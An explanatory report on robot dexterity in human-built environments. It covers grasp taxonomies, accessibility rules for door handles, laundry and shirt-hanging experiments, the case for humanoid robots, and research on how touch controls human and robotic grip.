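# Whether the human-built physical world gives people a lasting advantage over robots in dexterity and manipulation

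## What does it mean to say that the built world favours people?

A robot arm on a car-body line can weld the same seam all day because every part arrives in the same position and an engineer has worked out the arm's path beforehand. A robot clearing an unfamiliar kitchen table has no fixed positions or planned path to rely on. It has to find the cups among the newspapers, lift a greasy plate without losing the fork on top, work out which door hides the dishwasher, and carry on when somebody moves a chair. Most adults could do the job in a stranger's house without instructions.

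People build homes, tools and most workplaces to fit human hands and human height, and robots still handle objects there less reliably than people do. These two facts alone don't show that the built world gives people an advantage, or that the advantage will last. Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara (2007), in *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments*, asked why robots were "so glorious in the factory, but so incompetent in the home". Their answer was mostly about variation and uncertainty, and had little to do with the shape of the human body.

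### Manipulation, dexterity and the places where they happen

Manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by physical contact, as in grasping, turning, inserting or folding. In *Toward Robotic Manipulation*, Mason (2018) considers five definitions and settles on an agent's "control of its environment through selective contact". The word "selective" excludes things like an automatic door, which always moves the same thing in the same way. The definition does not require grasping. In a 14-second clip of the television cook Julia Child cutting up a potato, Mason counts more than 40 objects that she manipulates, nearly all of them slices. She grasps only the knife. She pushes the other objects with her fingers or the blade, or pins them against the work surface, which serves as an extra finger.

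Dexterity is harder to define, and some definitions assume an answer to this report's question. According to *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (2026), medical researchers first separated fine dexterity (coordinating the fingers on small objects) from gross dexterity (using the whole hand and arm on larger ones). Rehabilitation specialists later stressed speed and finishing the task, and more recent definitions add the ability to adapt to changes in the task or surroundings. Under these recent definitions, a photograph of a good grip is little evidence of dexterity, because dexterity shows only in movement.

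Roboticists have tended to define dexterity by the hand. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, reserves "dexterous manipulation" for robots with multi-fingered or human-like hands, and *Survey of Learning-based Approaches for Robotic In-Hand Manipulation* (2024) classes hands as dexterous or non-dexterous largely by how many independent movements they have. By these definitions, a robot with a simple claw lacks dexterity however well it ties a knot. Defining dexterity by performance, as the ability to manipulate many kinds of object precisely and to correct errors during contact, avoids this problem and makes the hand's importance an empirical question.

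A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a joint or mechanism can move. A rigid object in space has six, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm needs at least six to move the object to any position and turn it to face any direction. Many jobs need fewer, such as moving pieces from one flat surface to another. Mason notes that some arms with a simpler design do this job better.

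The arm ends in a gripper or a hand. A gripper is a simple robot hand, usually two parallel fingers or a suction cup. Mason compares the two-fingered kind to a vise, which can hold many different things between two plates. A multi-fingered hand has several jointed fingers, usually modelled on the human hand, so it can in principle use human tools. It can also reposition an object in its grasp, which a plain gripper mostly cannot do without outside help. For example, people can't pick up a pencil from a table in a writing grip, because the table is in the way. They pick it up another way and then adjust it with their fingers. A robot that can only grasp rigidly might have to put the pencil down again with its point over the table's edge and grasp it a second time.

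A structured environment is one that engineers have arranged so that the robot meets the same parts in the same positions each time. Kemp and colleagues mention some methods: mechanical feeders that constrain how a part can lie, lighting that suits the camera, and keeping people out while the robot moves. In an open environment, the objects, layout and people vary, and nobody has arranged them for a robot.

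A kitchen is both human-built and open, but a car plant is only human-built and a forest floor is only open. A single building can also combine open and closed conditions. *Robots can go all the way to Mars*, from the University of Cambridge, describes Amazon warehouses where robots carried whole shelves across the floor. The hardest step was taking one item off a shelf and putting it in a bin, because the item might be a pillow or a bicycle. The roboticist Fumiya Iida calls this a "last metre" problem.

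### Three claims in one

The claim that the built world favours people can mean that human-built places suit human bodies, that robots currently do worse than people in those places, or that this gap will last. Each meaning requires different evidence. Fit can be measured by comparing the height of a worktop or the force needed to open a door with the reach and strength of a particular body. Comparing current performance requires trials in which robots and people do the same chore under the same rules, in homes that are new to them. Nobody can yet observe how long the gap will last, so anyone who argues that it will last has to know what causes it and how fast each cause is changing.

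None of these claims implies another. A kitchen's dimensions could suit a robot perfectly, and the robot could still do badly there because the kitchen is messy. Kemp and colleagues list thirteen characteristics that make human environments challenging, and the match to human bodies is one of them. Many of the others concern variety and change, such as objects in odd places, cloth and liquids, pets, clutter and uneven light.

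The fit between everyday objects and the human body can also help robots. Most everyday things sit on flat surfaces that an adult can comfortably see and reach, and tools have handles for a hand-sized grip. A robot with cameras mounted high and a gripper of about the right size gets some of the same benefit. Kemp and colleagues thought that designers could copy such features selectively, without reproducing the whole human body. Jang (2020), in *Software and Hardware for General Robots*, disagreed. He thought the only viable body for a robot that is to do any task in human spaces was an adult-sized humanoid, with a roughly human body plan of two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. On either view, a robot can in principle share the fit that people have with the built world, so this fit does not easily support the claim that people will keep an advantage.

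Doors involve both kinds of difficulty. In *Sensing and Manipulating Built-for-Human Environments*, Brooks, Aryananda and colleagues (2004) chose them as the first target for a balancing robot with an arm, which was meant to find doors, open them and go through. The handle is at a height that suits a human arm, which is a question of fit. Recognising a door in an unfamiliar corridor is a question of variety, and would remain one even if architects placed every handle to suit the robot.

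### Place, body and control

A robot may drop a cup because of its surroundings (such as a crowded shelf), its body (fingers that are too thick, no sense of touch) or its control, the software that interprets sensor readings and determines how the robot moves. People tend to underrate control because their own is mostly unconscious. Jang filmed himself opening a packet of dates and counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills in 36 seconds. He had judged how much force the plastic needed, adjusted his grip when it slipped, and changed his approach when the seal would not open. He noticed these steps only when he watched the video frame by frame.

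Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot, often from a distance, is the most useful way to find out whether the robot's body or its control is limiting it. Engineers built the first remotely operated manipulators of this kind in 1945 so that people could handle nuclear materials from behind a barrier. Mason points out that teleoperation combines human perception and intelligence with robot hardware, so an experimenter can study the hardware without the limits of the software. If a robot can't load a dishwasher on its own but can when a person operates it, its body is good enough for that task and the failure came from its control. Kemp and colleagues drew this inference in 2007 from robots that could already do sophisticated household tasks under human control, though slowly and with great effort from the operator.

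A success under teleoperation is stronger evidence about what a robot hand can do than a failure is. The operator may feel little of what the robot touches and may see the scene from a bad angle, so a failure can be due to the interface as much as the hand. Two recent experimental designs help separate these two causes.

*Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) times people doing a task with their own hands, then times an expert and a non-expert doing it through a robot. The extra time reflects the combined effect of the robot's body and the interface, and the difference between the two operators gives some idea of how much of that time practice removes. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) keeps the same robot hand but changes what controls it. A person operates the hand first, then a program trained on 50 demonstrations of each task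 operates it over 15 trials. This comes close to isolating the effect of control, but the comparison is imperfect because the program's version of each task leaves out the stages in which the hand returns and puts the object down.

To test how the place affects what a robot can do, one would keep the robot and its software the same and change the room. Jang's clothes dryer is a good candidate. Its door swings to the right, close to a wall, and he judged that the PR2, a two-armed research robot, could not open it without its own base getting in the way. A narrower robot would solve the problem, but one could also remove this apparent defect without altering the robot, by moving the door's hinges to the other side or adding a motor that opens the door on command.

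Because the causes interact, it is hard to assign each a fixed percentage of the gap. A robot's body can also substitute for control. Kemp and colleagues describe a soft hand with a single motor that closes securely around objects even when their shape and position are known only roughly. Where the robot ends and its environment begins is also partly a choice. Mason asks why a powered vise should count as environment when engineers designed it along with the arm. An experiment can still measure how far the gap shrinks when one thing changes and the rest stay the same, though the result may differ from one kitchen to the next.

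### Better, cheaper, or the better use of time

"Advantage" is ambiguous too. In the plainest sense, a person has the advantage if they do the job better, with fewer breakages or in less time. Mason's comparison of animals and robots contrasts breadth with specialisation. An industrial robot can beat people at spray-painting a car body, but a seemingly minor variation in a task can defeat it. Who has the advantage therefore depends largely on how broadly the job is defined: the robot is better at painting a panel, but the person is better at doing whatever needs doing in a house. Mason also finds no common scale for comparing animals and robots. Engineers rate industrial arms by reach, load, speed and repeatability, but people don't use those measures to choose a cleaner.

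Cost is separate from dexterity. A clumsy robot may be the economical choice if it is cheap enough, and a highly dexterous one may never repay its price. Mason observes that a buyer can purchase a single arm, or an arm with only two or three joints, whereas an employer has to hire a whole person even if the job needs only a few of that person's abilities. But the other components and the work of fitting the system into a factory bring the total to several times the price of the arm.

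The remaining sense is what economists call comparative advantage, which people can have even when robots are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can clear 12 tables or pack 120 boxes, and a person can clear 10 tables or pack 20 boxes. In the time it takes to clear one table, the robot could pack 10 boxes, but the person could pack only 2. As long as robots are scarce, it makes sense for the robot to pack and the person to clear tables, even though the robot would clear them faster.

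This kind of advantage protects a person's role in the work but does not guarantee good pay. In an hour, the person clears as many tables as a robot does in ten-twelfths of an hour, so an employer who can get more robots has no reason to pay the person more than ten-twelfths of what a robot hour costs. The fact that people still do a job therefore does not show that they do it better than a robot could, or that it pays well.

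### Moravec's paradox

People discussing robot dexterity often cite an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but found it hard or even impossible to give one "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that this is because the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People therefore find reasoning harder than seeing and moving because evolution has had far less time to improve it.

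Moravec had already tried to quantify the difference, purely in terms of computing power. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) estimated that the visual part of the brain does the equivalent of 10,000 basic retinal operations a second, and that an efficient program on a typical computer needed about two minutes for one. He concluded that machine vision ran 100,000 times too slowly, but he seems to have made an arithmetic error, since 10,000 operations a second for 120 seconds makes 1.2 million.

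Later writers have questioned the explanation. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, objects that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that it was under strong selection. Mason explains the surprise without referring to when skills evolved. He imagines the brain as a conscious "thinker" and an unconscious "doer". The thinker chooses the chess move and the doer moves the piece. Because the thinker cannot inspect how the doer works, it assumes that moving the piece is simple.

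In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the observation behind the paradox. He argues that nobody has taken a fair sample of tasks and plotted how hard they are for people against how hard they are for machines. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks therefore make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. This is a strong objection to using the paradox as a forecast, but a weaker one to the more modest historical claim that engineers found it harder to build a machine that moves chess pieces well than one that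 chooses the moves.

Moravec's paradox compares kinds of task, reasoning on one side and perceiving and moving on the other, whereas the claim about the built world compares kinds of place. A one-year-old's skills also work in a meadow, and nearly all of the billion years of evolution Moravec cites had passed before people built anything. If Moravec was entirely right, a robot should be as clumsy in a wood as in a kitchen, and we could not infer from the paradox whether wider doors or lower shelves would help it.

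Moravec did discuss the variety of places in his 1984 essay. A fixed arm on an assembly line meets nearly identical conditions again and again, so cheap, specialised methods work better there than general ones. Special grippers are no longer worth their cost once a robot has to handle many different, unexpected objects.

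## Why are places and objects made for people hard for robots?

Places and objects made for people can be hard for robots because they fit robots poorly or because they vary. Poor fit can make a robot fail even in a kitchen where nothing ever changes, because the shelf is too high for its arm or the drawer handle too thin for its fingers. Stairs that it can't climb and tools shaped for a human hand are also problems of fit. Variation, the subject of Moravec's remark about special grippers, includes clutter, soft materials, hidden contents, and objects that have moved since the robot's last visit. Engineers can fix poor fit once, with a longer arm or a bigger handle, but they can't fix variation that way because the next basket of washing will be different again.

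A trial of home robots in Wuhan has run into problems with fit and with keeping track of objects. *全国首个家庭通用机器人登陆武汉* (2026) ("China's first general-purpose home robot arrives in Wuhan"), from the Chinese technology news service 快科技, describes a robot 1.67 metres tall, with grippers for hands and a wheeled base. Its developers plan to cut the volume of the base by 60% to suit narrow passages and small flats, and to extend the robot's reach to 2.2 metres. When the robot first enters a home, it scans the rooms and maps the furniture. If the layout changes, the resident tells it to learn the home again, which takes a few minutes. The new map shows where the sofa has moved, but not which drawer the scissors are in that day.

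### How many grips does a home require?

People hold things in many ways, which researchers have been classifying for about a century. *A Survey of Multifingered Robotic Manipulation* describes an early scheme by Schlesinger that had six categories based on the object, such as cylindrical, spherical and hook grasps. The anatomist John Napier sorted grips by purpose instead. In a power grip, the fingers press the object against the palm and the thumb reinforces them, as when somebody swings a hammer. In a precision grip, the pads of the fingers and thumb hold the object between them, as with a needle. The same object can require both grips. People often loosen a tight jar lid with a power grip and then spin it off with their fingertips.

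Later researchers added an intermediate class, which includes holding a key between the thumb and the side of the index finger. The standard list today comes from Feix and colleagues, who defined a grasp as any posture in which one hand holds an object securely. *Taxonomy based analysis of force exchanges during object grasping and manipulation* explains that they found 33 types, which reduce to 17 broader classes. They also used the idea of a "virtual finger", meaning one or more fingers, or the palm, acting as a unit. Every grasp needs at least two virtual fingers pressing against each other. A plain two-fingered gripper has exactly two, so it can hold many objects but has no finger left to pull a trigger.

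The power and precision labels describe a grip's purpose better than how the hand produces it. *A quantitative taxonomy of human hand grasps* grouped grasps by measured muscle activity and movement, and the power and precision grasps were mostly spread across the same five groups.

*Grasp Frequency and Usage in Daily Household and Machine Shop Tasks* (Bullock, Zheng and colleagues, 2013) examined which grasps people use at work. Two housekeepers and two machinists wore head-mounted cameras in their usual workplaces, and the researchers recorded the type and duration of every grasp in 7.45 hours of video per person. Five grasps accounted for 80% of the housekeepers' time, and ten for 80% of the machinists'. The most common grasps across the four people included wrapping the whole hand around an object such as a drinking glass, pinching a plate between the thumb and the side of the finger,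 and holding a small object with the thumb and two fingers.

Four people is a small sample, but other data are similar. *Human grasping database for activities of daily living* reports that power grasps took up 52% of the time in housekeeping and precision grasps 33%, close to the 55% and 33% that Bullock's two housekeepers averaged. The mix depends on the chore, with power grasps making up 56% of the time in laundry, largely because of the iron, and precision grasps more than half in food preparation. The O&P EDGE's *Study suggests DEKA hand users relied on fewer grips at home* describes 21 users of a powered prosthetic arm that offers only a few grips. They used its power grip 55% of the time at home, against 23% in test sessions. The clinical tests called for a wider mix of grips than the users' homes did, though some users may have left awkward jobs at home to their other hand.

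Bullock and colleagues measured how long people used each grasp, so their results don't show that a robot with five grasps could do 80% of the housework. A person may hold a mop for ten minutes but turn a key in two seconds, and if the robot can't turn the key, it can't start mopping. If a chore needed ten different grasps, and each had an independent 80% chance of being one the robot could manage, the robot could complete the chore only about one time in nine. Real chores reuse the same grasps, so this exaggerates the problem, but a rare grasp can still matter far more than its share of the time suggests. A list of grasps also leaves out the movement of an object within the hand.

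Attempts to use human tools with robot hands provide more direct evidence. In *HumDex* (2026), a humanoid under human control had to hold a barcode scanner and pull its trigger with a spare finger, which the paper describes as extremely challenging for simpler hands. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), a set of 15 household challenges for robots, the roboticist Benjie Holson similarly assumed that a spray bottle would require one strong, independently moving finger. Within months, Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its robot with simple grippers had cleaned a window using a spray bottle. The robot also picked up a key, turned it round without putting it down, and used it in a lock. Holson had once worked with a robot that had an elaborate hand with 22 degrees of freedom on one arm and a big two-fingered gripper on the other. When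 controlling it remotely, he ended up using the gripper for most tasks.

A poor fit between gripper and object seems to rule out a few specific jobs completely, but it leaves most of the list possible at least some of the time. Physical Intelligence's robot could not reach inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a metal tool. When Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, nobody had claimed his prize for using a key dropped into one hand without help from the other hand.

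### Parts that a closed fist can work

American law already limits how much dexterity a building may require. Section 309.4 of the standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers "operable parts" such as door handles, switches and controls. People must be able to work them with one hand, without "tight grasping, pinching, or twisting of the wrist", and with no more than 5 pounds of force (22.2 newtons), according to WBDG's *Operable parts of objects*. The U.S. Access Board's *Chapter 3 Operable Parts* suggests trying to operate a part with a closed fist; if that works, the part is usable. The standards don't require this test, but the agency calls it reliable.

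The rule exists because many people can't grip. In a study of people who use wheelchairs and other wheeled devices, available through the accessibility site Corada, about 12% of the sample had very limited or no grasping ability. One of its examples is drawers that open only with a tight pinch, but would open easily with a better handle and rollers underneath.

Fixtures that people can use without closing their fingers are also easier for a robot whose fingers can do little more than close. A closed gripper can push down a lever handle much as a fist can. A round doorknob is harder because the robot has to squeeze and twist at the same time, and it will lose its hold if it gets either force wrong. The accessibility rule's 5-pound limit also allows for a light arm with small motors. The rule has been removing some of the difficulty for robots, although it wasn't written for them.

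How much it removes is less clear. A robot from the research institute IHMC Robotics went through a round-knob door in 18 seconds in October 2025, so engineers can overcome the obstacle of knobs. Doors also pose problems besides the handle. Many close by themselves, so a robot pulling one open has to hold it back with another limb or get through quickly. Holson once programmed a robot to do this with a lever-handled door, but it took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

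The rule also has gaps that matter for robots. Keys don't count as an operable part of the lock, so they are exempt even though turning one requires tight pinching and twisting, according to the trade site iDigHardware. California's version exempts fuel nozzles and electric-vehicle connectors from the force limit, according to Corada's *2016 California Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide*. More importantly, the ADA generally doesn't apply to private houses, and a rule about handles and switches doesn't cover jars, food packets, shoelaces or shirts.

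### From the laundry basket to the rail

Moving a dress shirt from somewhere in a basket of clean washing to a hanger is a good example of variation, because hardly anything about the shirt stays the same from one moment to the next.

To pick a shirt out of a heap of laundry, a robot must first find it. A camera shows only the top surface of the heap, and the software has to work out where one garment stops and another begins, then guess at what is hidden. The shirt may be inside out, with a sleeve trapped under something else, or a pair of trousers may be twisted around a towel, as Wai-keung Fung notes in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Experimenters often skip this stage. In one task from *RoboColosseum* (2026), a robot loads a washing machine in real homes in Malaysia, but the T-shirt and trousers lie separately on a nearby table, the lid is already open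 and the drum is empty.

Then the robot has to lift the shirt. People can feel whether they have a good hold, whether a second garment is coming up too, and whether the cloth has begun to slide. If a robot can't feel these things, its grip can look secure and still fail. In *HoMMI* (2026), a robot had to pick up a cloth with both hands and carry it to a bin. With one stripped-down version of its control software, the robot never succeeded. It either missed the cloth or caught only one edge, and the cloth later slipped off.

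Once the shirt is in the air, it hangs in folds that hide the collar and shoulders, the parts the robot needs. *Reactive In-Air Clothing Manipulation with Confidence-Aware Dense Correspondence and Visuotactile Affordance* (2025) describes a method for handling this with two arms that have touch sensors in their grippers. The software estimates which part of a shirt each point in the camera image belongs to and gives each estimate a confidence score. If the score for a useful point passes a set threshold, the robot grasps there. Otherwise, it grasps a low point that looks easy to hold, so that the cloth unfurls and more of it becomes visible. The touch sensors check whether there is fabric between the fingers, and if there isn't, the robot turns the shirt and tries again without letting go. When it has two good holds, it pulls the fabric taut, using the sensors to detect the tension. It can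 then carry the shirt to a peg with a fixed movement, so nearly all of the method's sophistication is in the steps that make this movement possible.

In *CLASP* (2025), a two-armed robot handling real clothes succeeded in 94% of attempts at hanging but only 66% at flattening. *χ0* (2026), however, labels hanging a collared shirt as "hard" and flattening and folding a T-shirt as "easy", even though the collared shirt starts out flat. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because "hanging" can mean anything from dropping a collar over a peg to working a hanger into both shoulders. We can learn little from a success rate for hanging clothes without knowing how the shirt started and where it had to finish.

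To turn an inside-out sleeve the right way, a person reaches down it, pinches the cuff and pulls it back through, working by feel because the cuff is out of sight. Holson's version of the chore includes an inside-out sleeve and at least one button, and in 2025 he guessed that robots were 3 to 10 years from managing it. Physical Intelligence did not attempt it because the robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The chore is otherwise mostly about handling variation, but the sleeve is a problem of fit because shirtmakers cut sleeves for human arms. Nobody had claimed the prize when Holson set his second round of challenges.

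With a hanger, the robot has to handle a second object that moves. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, reports tests of putting clothes on hangers with a two-armed robot on wheels. GR-3 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. ByteDance trained it for this task on 116 hours of recordings of people operating the robot. ByteDance scored each trial by progress through four steps: picking up the hanger, putting in the right shoulder, putting in the left shoulder, and hanging the shirt on the rack. Average progress was 86.7% with familiar clothes laid out much as in training, 83.9% when the experimenters rotated and crumpled them, and 75.8% with clothes that were new to the robot. These averages include partial credit for unfinished attempts, so they are not success rates.

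Getting the left shoulder onto the hanger was the hardest step. By then the left side of the collar had often folded behind the hanger, and the robot had to pull it out with one gripper while holding the hanger with the other. Sometimes the hanger slipped during this step, and the attempt then failed at the rack. A person would probably feel the hanger start to slip and tighten their grip.

Finally, the robot has to find the rail with its hands full. In the HoMMI experiment, the bin could be out of view once the robot had picked up the cloth, so the robot had to look for the bin. It succeeded in 90% of trials when it could move its neck and 75% when it couldn't. A robot holding a hanger must also judge whether the hook has caught on the rail before it lets go.

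Robots do much better when most of this variation is removed. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a purpose-built robot from the French company Gobano Robotics that spent an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, picking white towels from a heap and folding them. It succeeded 99.5% of the time, at 68% of a human worker's pace. Towels are as soft as shirts, and these started in a heap, so softness can't be the whole problem. But towels have no sleeves, collars or buttons, and these were all much alike. Gobano's robot also differs from the shirt-hanging ones in other ways, so the reduced variation may not explain all of its success. Still, only weeks earlier, Fung wrote that no robot could reliably do the whole laundry process, from sorting clothes to ironing them.

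### The argument for a robot shaped like a person

Companies that make humanoids argue that a human-shaped robot would solve both difficulties. People have already built the world around the human body, so a robot with the same body should be able to use it as it is, including the stairs that stop an ordinary wheeled robot. Nobody would need to design a separate machine for every job. The chief executive of the humanoid company Figure contrasts millions of specialised robots with "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". This argument adds mass production to Jang's case for an adult-sized humanoid.

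The same humanlike body is also supposed to help robots handle variation by letting them learn from people doing ordinary tasks. Figure argues that engineers can transfer skills directly from everyday video to its robots, because the robots see from a human viewpoint and have joints similar to a person's. Tesla trains its Optimus robot on recordings of workers who wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do things like fold T-shirts.

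Rodney Brooks, lead author of the 2004 paper on the door-opening robot, quotes these plans in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) and accepts the goal but not the forecast. He says the appeal of a humanoid is that it can take over an existing job without anyone changing how the work is done. To do that, it must be about as good at manipulation as the person it replaces. He thinks humanoids will not reach that level for decades, partly because video does not capture what people feel by touch. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

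Brooks's condition follows from what the makers promise. If a humanoid can do nine-tenths of a cleaner's work but can't manage sleeves, keys or tight lids, the employer must split the job and send a person to do the rest, which is the kind of reorganisation the human shape was meant to avoid. A robot that does one job in a place arranged for it doesn't have to meet the same standard. Gobano's towel folder works at 68% of the human pace, but in 18 hours it folds as many towels as a person would in about 12. That is a good argument for a towel-folding machine, but a much weaker one for a humanoid.

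The case for copying the human body also looks weaker after Holson's challenges. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks without human-like hands or force sensors. Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base, because a humanoid falls over when it loses power. Centaur robots can't climb stairs, but many homes and workplaces don't need them to.

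Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, though the company had not tried to maximize this rate. Holson warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. Human proportions would not help a robot handle an unfamiliar sock, so any advantage humanoids have there has to come from the recordings of people. Brooks objects that those recordings show how hands move but don't capture what they feel.

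## What can human hands do that robot hands cannot?

How much it matters that recordings leave out feeling depends on what touch contributes to handling an object. Suppose somebody lifts a glass that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams), with the thumb on one side and the fingers on the other. Only friction holds it up. In the simplest model, the glass stays in the hand as long as

$$2\mu N \geq W,$$

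where $W$ is the weight, $N$ is the force with which each side presses, and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. If $\mu$ is 0.5, pressing with 3 newtons is just enough. If the glass is wet and $\mu$ drops to 0.25, it takes 6 newtons, and a hand that still presses with 3 will drop it. Always pressing with 20 newtons would save the glass but crush a paper cup.

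A camera gives only a rough idea of how slippery an object is. People find out by touching it, and they keep checking for as long as they hold it.

### How touch controls a grip

Much of what physiologists know about touch in the hand comes from recordings of single nerve fibres. *Tactile sensory coding in the glabrous skin of the human hand* (Johansson and Vallbo, 1983) reviews experiments in which researchers put thin tungsten electrodes through the skin into a nerve of an awake volunteer, then pressed, tapped and stretched the skin of the hand. It puts the number of touch-sensitive nerve fibres in the hand's hairless skin at about 17,000. *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020) traces this figure to a 1979 study by Johansson and Vallbo, which it calls the gold standard. The figure is a count of fibres, though writers often report it as a count of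 receptors. One fibre often branches to tens of receptors, and the hand has more than 155,000 receptors of one type alone.

Different fibres respond to different things. Some fire only while the skin is moving, so they signal when a finger touches something or lets go. Others keep firing for as long as the pressure lasts, most strongly where an edge presses into the skin. At the very tip of the finger, neighbouring fibres of either type are only about a millimetre apart. Some of the deeper fibres respond to vibration. They are most sensitive between 100 and 300 cycles a second, when a movement of a thousandth of a millimetre can make them fire. Other deeper fibres respond when something pulls the skin sideways.

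When a person starts to lift the glass, its weight drags on the fingertips and stretches the skin before anything slips. Johansson and Vallbo thought the stretch-sensitive fibres could signal this drag and so help set the grip force. *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans* cites later studies in which the same fibres encoded the force of a fingertip grip. If the grip is too weak, the edge of the contact area begins to slide while the middle still sticks. Receptors near the skin's surface detect the faint vibrations this causes, and the person squeezes harder before the glass visibly moves.

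People also set much of the force in advance. As Brooks explains, Johansson found that they judge what an object is made of, predict the force it will need, and adapt quickly if they are wrong. For example, someone who mistakes an empty milk carton for a full one may jerk it into the air.

A robot probably doesn't need 17,000 touch sensors to do housework. Corniani and Saal estimate that people lose 5–8% of their touch fibres every decade after early adulthood. Somebody in their seventies therefore has roughly a quarter to a third fewer than they once had, yet most people of that age can still make a bed.

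### Lighting a match with numb fingertips

Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two films from Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the same task takes her about four times as long, though she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. She tries several times to get a match out of the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She goes back to the box, straightens the matches, gets hold of one and fumbles to turn it the right way round before lighting it.

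The woman's fourfold slowdown shows that losing feeling in the fingertips can badly slow somebody who can see what she is doing and whose muscles work normally. If she made the numbed attempt second, she had already practiced, so unfamiliarity with the task wouldn't explain the delay. But one person's result can't show whether a slowdown that large is typical. A match is also an extreme object because it is thin and light and the fingers hide much of it, so numb fingertips would probably make less difference to somebody using a broom.

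The film also can't show how well she might have learned to cope. She had just lost a sense she had used all her life, whereas software trained without touch has never relied on it. She still managed to light the match, slowly and clumsily, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks starts from the premise that human dexterity depends on touch, citing the match films and about fifty years of physiology. He then argues that most of the data companies use to train humanoids leaves touch out. Video contains no touch data, and examples produced by a person controlling a robot contain little, because little information about force or touch gets back to the operator. Brooks quotes Holson, who adds that operators find it hard to do much more with a robot's fingers than open and close them. Software that imitates these examples is therefore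 learning from people who, much like the woman with numb fingertips, can feel little of what they are handling.

Another of Brooks's premises is that programs learned to recognise speech and label images from data that engineers had already prepared. A typical speech recogniser receives sound in overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, divided into frequency bands. These methods grew out of work on telephone networks, where engineers had to find out how much of a voice they could discard before the listener stopped understanding it. Cameras and image formats similarly preserve what a person needs to recognise a distant scene. Touch has no comparable technology. People have no established way to record what a hand feels, store it, send it and play it back to another hand, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal a robot needs.

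He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. Most systems learn to go straight from the current sensor readings to the next movement. People often seem to follow a plan, such as grasping the match, turning it and striking it, and use touch to adjust the plan as they go.

If all this is right, more video alone won't make robots dexterous. The argument is weakest where it moves from people to robots. People depend on touch, but a robot might get the same information in another way. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, sold a gripper with a camera inside it, so a robot could see an object from its hand, where people have no eyes. The history of speech and image recognition also gives the argument some support, but it amounts to a few cases, and touch may not need its own technology if engineers can borrow one.

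### Robots with touch and robots without it

Some engineers use cameras to give robots a sense of touch. Scientific American's *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers* describes DenseTact, a gripper tip made of translucent silicone gel with a light and a camera inside. An object pressed against the gel dents it, which changes how the light reflects, and software works out the shape of the surface from the camera's picture. One robot with these tips can rub silk between two fingers and tell whether it is holding one, two or three layers, with more than 98% accuracy. Engineers can store and send these pictures like any other video, which answers part of Brooks's objection, but they still can't easily reproduce the touch for a person. Brooks praises a device from MIT in which a robot hand is fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand and copies its movements. Sensors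 on the robot hand record touch, but the wearer feels only the forces at the joints.

*DexTacWAM* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what touch adds when a robot learns from it. The two-handed robot has touch sensors on all ten fingertips. The researchers converted each sensor's output to a greyscale image and passed it through a network already trained on ordinary images, so they did not have to build one for touch. The software then learned to predict the next camera images and touch readings, and used these predictions to choose the robot's movements. It needed about four hours of recordings to adapt to touch, plus roughly 100 demonstrations of each task.

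Over six tasks, with 20 trials of each, the new system averaged 70.6 out of 100. The best competing system averaged 38.0, and two systems without touch averaged about 27. The scoring must include partial credit, because several task scores are not multiples of five, as they would be if each trial were pass-or-fail. The new system's advantage over the two without touch depended heavily on the task. It scored 60 with both a pair of tongs and a bottle cap, while the other two scored 0 and 5 with the tongs and 45 and 40 with the bottle cap.

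Touch sensors alone did not produce this lead. One of the competing systems used touch and averaged 18.2, less than either system without it. When Yuan and colleagues kept the touch data but removed the part of their system that predicted future touch, the average on four of the tasks fell from 74.7 to 26.6. This supports Brooks's suspicion that going straight from sensation to movement is the wrong thing to learn. How much of the lead came from touch is less clear, because the other systems also represented movements differently. Yuan and colleagues agree with Brooks that touch data are scarce and expensive, but 100 demonstrations per task is a modest requirement.

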